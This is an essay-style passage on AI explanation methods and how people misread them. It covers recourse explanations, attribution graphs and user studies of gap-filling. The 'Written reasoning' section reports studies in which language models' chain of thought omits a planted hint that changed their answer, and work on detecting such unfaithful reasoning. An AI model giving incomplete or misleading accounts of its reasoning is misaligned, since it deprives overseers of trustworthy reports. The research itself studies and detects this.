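Whether an omission misleads also depends on what the explanation is for. A *recourse* explanation is meant to help a refused loan applicant get a different decision next time, for example by paying down debt. Suppose that the largest factor in the refusal was her gender. Sullivan accepts that a recourse explanation may leave out the main reasons for a decision, provided that the applicant can act on it and the lender makes clear that it does not explain why the model decided as it did. Advice to pay down her debt can be good and still deceive her if it is taken as the reason for the refusal. In terms of the folk concepts, the lender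 has omitted a representation cause, and an applicant who wants to know why she was refused will assume it was because of her debt.

Physicists who use the gas law know where it is inaccurate, but most people who receive an explanation of an AI don't know where the explanation is inaccurate. Sullivan therefore wants explanations to make clear that they are simplified. This suggests that telling people what is missing would be an easier remedy than giving them a complete story. A note under the highlight could explain that it shows which word mattered but not how the classifier interpreted it. The explainee still wouldn't know how the classifier interpreted the word, but she might be less confident in whatever she assumed.

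### Written reasoning

The same procedure can be extended to two newer kinds of explanation that Jacovi and colleagues did not diagnose. The first is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. Unlike older rationales, which were attempts to justify a decision, a chain of thought can affect the answer. It provides something like an internal representation, often with some of the causes. To find out which causes it omits, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer. They then look at the cases where the model switches to that answer.

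Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test on three small open models with three types of hint. In every setting, they counted at least 80% of the switched answers as having reasoning that didn't mention the hint. The figure is rough, because their judge, a language model, caught only 31% of actual mentions. In folk-concept terms, the reasoning omits a representation cause. A reader will assume that the question alone led to the answer and will wrongly expect the same answer without the hint, because in these cases the hint changed the answer.

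Researchers usually call such reasoning unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava argue that much of it may only be incomplete, because a short text can't include everything that influenced the model. They sampled many answers to the same question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the professor. It was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. More attempts helped little when the hint was metadata or black squares next to the answer.

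They also paired the original question, without the hint, with the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the professor hint, and the hinted answer became more likely. So the reasoning carried part of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint, which is evidence that it wasn't just a justification made up afterwards.

The distinction between unfaithful and incomplete reasoning matters to anyone who wants to know whether a model misreports its reasoning. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) also separates the two failures in one of its prompts, which tells the model not to misstate its reasoning or omit anything causally important. But the distinction does little to help a reader who sees one attempt rather than 16, because she will form the same false expectation in either case.

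### Tracing internal features

The second newer kind of explanation comes closer to the complete story. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They built a replacement model that approximates the original but swaps many of its neurons for *features*, units that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They then drew an *attribution graph*, which connects the words of the prompt to the features those words activate, and those features to the output. "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

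To check the graph, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

Here "Dallas" is the representation cause, the Texas features are the internal representation, and the swap with California is a contrast case. Unlike causal probing, the graph also connects the representation to the part of the input that produced it, so it would help distinguish a representation caused by whiskers from one caused by grass.

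The graphs also have gaps, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their graphs didn't explain the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, though researchers have since begun to trace these. The graphs also contain "error nodes" for whatever the replacement model failed to reproduce, and nobody can interpret those. In the Dallas example, the model had a more direct shortcut alongside the two-step route, so an explainee who sees only a simplified diagram may expect the model to identify the state first every time.

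She also has to guess about the names of the features. Researchers name a feature by looking at texts that activate it, and Lindsey and colleagues describe some of their labels as "very rough interpretations". They also found that features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were active before the model began the second line of a couplet, and they call this planning. They found such features in about half the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether the model didn't plan the rest or their tools missed the planning. Someone who hears that Claude plans its rhymes will probably expect it to do so in every poem. Friedman and Duede's warning about assigning everyday mental categories to internal states also applies here.

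Newer systems automate much of the labeling. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model sort features into groups. On prompts about capitals, it found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 cases. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, used one language model to describe what a group of features does and a simulator to score the description. This resembles the coherence test, except that a machine takes the explainee's place. A good score is evidence that the description supports correct predictions, but a person may infer more from a word like "planning" than the simulator does.

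Wang, He and colleagues (2026) combine the two kinds of explanation in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. They translate a model's internal computation into words at each step of its written reasoning, then train a classifier on these descriptions to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. If the hint about the professor appeared in the description of the computation but not in the written reasoning, a reader could discover the missing cause without first guessing that there was a hint.

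## Do people misread explanations in the way the paper predicts?

Jacovi and colleagues did not run a user study, so their diagnoses are predictions about real people. Two of the predictions in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* are fairly easy to test. One is that people fill in whatever an explanation leaves out, often wrongly. The other is that they take an explanation of a single decision as a general rule about how the AI behaves.

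### Filling gaps in accurate explanations

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested for gap-filling in 200 UK crowd workers, 79% of whom reported negligible or no knowledge of machine learning. Each participant read about a model that used seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI), to classify people as at high or low risk of a disease. For 101 participants, the model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. For the other 99, it was a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether their glucose is above some threshold.

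Each participant saw four explanations and judged two statements about each as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the two statements. For example, a bar chart of feature importance showed that glucose mattered most to the model. It did not show whether a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk, because the bars gave only the size of each measurement's influence. Each explanation was about a different disease and patient, so participants had little chance to use one explanation to answer questions about the next.

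| Explanation | What it shows | What it leaves open | Correct on stated information | Correct on unstated information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | How one person's result changes as two measurements vary | Whether those two matter most | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | How much the model relies on each measurement overall | Whether raising a measurement raises the risk | 68% | about 20% |
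| Counterfactual | A change to two measurements that would have altered one person's result | Whether those two matter most | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | The equation with its weights, or the tree | The combined effect of two measurements, or which one matters most for one person | 50% | about 27% |

For unstated information, Xuan and colleagues give an exact figure only for counterfactuals and show the rest in a chart. The approximate figures are estimates from their regression coefficients.

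Random guessing would get a third of the answers right, so on three of the four explanations participants did worse than chance at recognizing what they hadn't been told. On average, they chose "cannot infer" for only 1.9 of the eight questions. If the estimates in the table are right, they chose it about 1.1 times on the four questions where it was correct and 0.8 times on the four where it was wrong, so they could barely tell the two kinds of question apart.

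Some of them may have avoided "cannot infer" just because it feels like giving up. The confidence ratings are some evidence against this. Participants who answered correctly about stated information were more confident than those who didn't, but on unstated information, the people who misread the explanation were more confident. The latter difference was statistically significant only for feature importance and model architecture. We wouldn't expect this from people who were only guessing. But "cannot infer" is also a natural choice for someone who feels unsure, which would lower the average confidence of those who got the answer right.

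The study is a good test of gap-filling because the explanations were perfectly faithful, so inaccurate explanations could not have caused participants' mistakes. Both models are simple enough to check an explanation against directly. With a neural network, a participant might go wrong because the explanation misdescribed the network, and it would be hard to tell that from a misreading.

One weakness is that the questions suggest the inference to participants. Someone looking at the bar chart might never have wondered whether insulin raises the risk until a statement mentioned it. The results show that people will endorse or reject a claim the explanation doesn't support, which is a bit weaker than showing that they come up with such claims themselves.

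Xuan and colleagues also conclude that explanations mislead more when they are easier to understand, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants did significantly better on the unstated information with counterfactuals than with any of the other three explanation types. But their scores for feature importance and decision surfaces did not differ significantly from their scores for model architecture, which they rated the hardest to understand. Participants who understood more of the stated information were not significantly better or worse at recognizing what was missing.

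### Unsupported guesses and wrong ones

A guess that goes beyond the explanation can still be right. High BMI is a well-known risk factor for diabetes, and in the logistic regression, reducing glucose and BMI together lowered the predicted risk. The bar chart gave no basis for concluding that BMI raises the risk, but someone who concluded this might test her mental model many times without finding a contradiction. Since the study counted every answer except "cannot infer" as an error, it measured how often people fill gaps, not how often this leads to the contradictions that Jacovi and colleagues define as failure.

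It also can't show whether the gaps follow the four folk concepts. All the questions were about how much the measurements mattered or what changing them would do. None were about external causes or how the model represented anything, and a model that adds up seven weighted numbers hardly has an internal representation to guess at.

The counterfactual results don't fit the folk-concept account well. In its terms, a counterfactual supplies representation causes and a contrast case but omits the internal representation. Participants tended to infer that the two measurements in the sentence were the most important ones. Relative importance isn't one of the four concepts, so researchers would not have predicted this error from the account. The evidence that people apply folk categories to machines comes from other work, such as Gyevnar and colleagues' study of self-driving cars, but that evidence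 doesn't show that omitting a category causes a misreading. To test that, researchers would have to add one missing concept at a time and see whether the corresponding errors disappear.

The study offers a little support for the paper's call to look beyond expertise when describing the people who receive explanations. More educated participants were better at recognizing unstated information, while a technical background and knowledge of machine learning made no significant difference. The effect of education was small, and all the personal characteristics together explained only 7% of the variation in scores.

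### From one decision to a general rule

The prediction about generalizing follows from how Jacovi and colleagues define success. If an explanation is supposed to help people predict further cases, they have to generalize from it, whatever scope its designers intended.

They also find the usual term for explanations of a whole model, "global", ambiguous. Explaining a model can mean explaining how it came to be the model it is, for example by describing what one component of a network does, and the contrast case is then a different model. It can also mean explaining the model's behavior over many inputs, such as high test scores that depend on a shortcut in the test questions. The contrast case is then the same model on questions without the shortcut. Someone told only that an explanation is global doesn't know which comparison to make.

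Chromik and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence for the prediction. According to Xuan and colleagues, people in Chromik's experiment who saw explanations of individual decisions drew conclusions about the whole model and overestimated how well they understood it. Psychologists call this overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

Xuan and colleagues did not test the same thing, because their questions about decision surfaces and counterfactuals were about the person whose result the explanation described. They say they found the opposite tendency, in which people infer local information from a global explanation, and they give feature importance as an example. But the statement they used was about how raising "one's BMI" would change the predicted risk, not about any particular patient. The error seems to be more about the direction of an effect than its scope.

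### Predicting what people will infer

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) try to predict what people will fill a gap with, as well as that they will fill it, when the explanation is an image heatmap, also called a saliency map. They start from research on how people form beliefs about other agents, and from work on similarity.

According to their theory, people first assume that the AI will classify an image as they would. They then compare the AI's map with the maps they would have drawn to justify each possible answer. Suppose the image shows a toaster, and the choice is between "toaster" and "quill". If the AI's map looks more like the one a person would have drawn for "quill", that person shifts toward expecting the AI to answer "quill".

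The size of the shift comes from Bayes' rule. With two possible labels, A and B, the theory reduces to

P(A | map) / P(B | map) = [P(A) / P(B)] × exp(λ(s_A − s_B))

Here P(A) is the probability that someone who hasn't seen the map expects the AI to answer A, and s_A is the similarity between the AI's map and the one people draw for A. The constant λ, fitted to the data, determines how much a difference in similarity matters. The exponential comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who showed that people generalize less from one thing to another as the two become less similar, with a roughly exponential decline.

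Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of people expect "toaster" and 30% expect "quill" before they see the map. The similarities are 0.3 for "toaster" and 0.7 for "quill", and λ is 4. The map then multiplies the odds of "quill" by e^1.6, or about 5, which raises the share of people who expect "quill" to about 68%.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 89 images, 59 of which the AI had misclassified. Participants had to say which of two labels the AI had chosen. One group of 41 people saw only the images, and their answers provided the starting probabilities. Another 46 people also saw the maps. Two other groups, of 65 and 72 people, outlined the regions that mattered for the true label and for the alternative.

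Without maps, participants expected the AI to give the true label 73% of the time, although it had done so for only a third of the images. They may have been projecting their own judgments onto the AI, or they may simply have believed that AI is usually accurate. Images that people find easy can't distinguish between these explanations, because participants would expect the true label either way.

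Seeing the maps improved participants' predictions by 14 percentage points on the images the AI had misclassified, and slightly worsened them on the rest. This fits the theory, since a strange map makes people doubt the obvious answer, which helps only when the AI gave a different one. For 33 of the 89 images, participants predicted the AI's answer less accurately with the map than without it.

Across the images, the theory's predictions of how often participants would be right correlated strongly with how often they were (Spearman's ρ = 0.86). Yang and colleagues had not preregistered this correlation, although they had preregistered six hypotheses, all of which the data supported. The correlation also makes the theory look somewhat better than it should, because one of the inputs was what the control group had said about the same images. The full theory predicted responses significantly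 more accurately than a version that ignored the maps, reducing mean squared error by 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024). This is better evidence that people compare maps in the way the theory describes.

Applied to a saliency map, the folk-concept account implies that the map leaves out the model's internal representation and that viewers will guess at it. The account doesn't predict which guess they will make, how many people will make it, or for which images the map will do harm.

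However, the theory of Yang and colleagues predicts only which label people will expect. A participant who correctly predicts "quill" may have no idea what in the toaster led the AI to that label, and her mistake may show up on the next image. The theory also requires people to draw maps for every image, and applying it to text would require a measure of similarity that nobody has yet tested for this use.

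The two accounts seem compatible to me in substance, if not in method,

 since both have people reason about the AI from their own case. The folk concepts could indicate where an explanation has a gap, and a theory of projection could indicate what people will put there. Participants who already associate BMI with diabetes, for example, would read that direction into a bar chart that shows none. For decision surfaces and counterfactuals, Xuan and colleagues suggest confirmation bias instead, with people assuming that whatever appears in an explanation must be what matters most.

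### How later researchers have used the idea

Xuan and colleagues call their work closely related to the folk concepts of behavior. They took from Jacovi and colleagues the general point that people may understand something other than what an explanation was designed to communicate. They did not use the four concepts to choose their questions or classify the errors.

They also describe the earlier work inaccurately. In the preprint, they write that it focused exclusively on local feature attribution and observed users inferring global information. The folk-concepts paper also covers training examples, concept attribution and written rationales, and it did not involve observing users. That passage cites a different paper, on trust in AI, which Jacovi and Goldberg wrote with Ana Marasović and Tim Miller in 2021, so this may be a mix-up between the two.

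Some of the same researchers later proposed a remedy in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025). They list what ten kinds of explanation state and leave unstated, then look for pairs that fill each other's gaps. Suppose a model predicts someone's risk of a heart attack, and feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most. That person may conclude that lowering their cholesterol would be enough. A counterfactual shows that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would change the prediction, but on its own it could make them think that those two factors matter most. Presenting the two explanations together corrects both mistakes.

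This resembles the paper's call for complete explanations, but the two groups disagree about what is missing. For feature attribution, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues list the interactions between features and the features' overall importance, while Jacovi and colleagues list the internal representation and, for text, the contrast case. The man with high cholesterol could receive both explanations and still not know how the model represents cholesterol, though it's unclear whether he would need to.

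Xuan, Sokol and colleagues also doubt that it would be enough to list what an explanation omits or to let people question the AI freely. They argue that the list would be long enough to overwhelm people, and that free questioning does not guarantee that people will learn what they need. The second doubt applies to the interactive questioning that Jacovi and colleagues recommend. Neither group has tested its remedy on users, but the 2025 paper includes a plan to compare paired explanations with plain statements of what each explanation omits.
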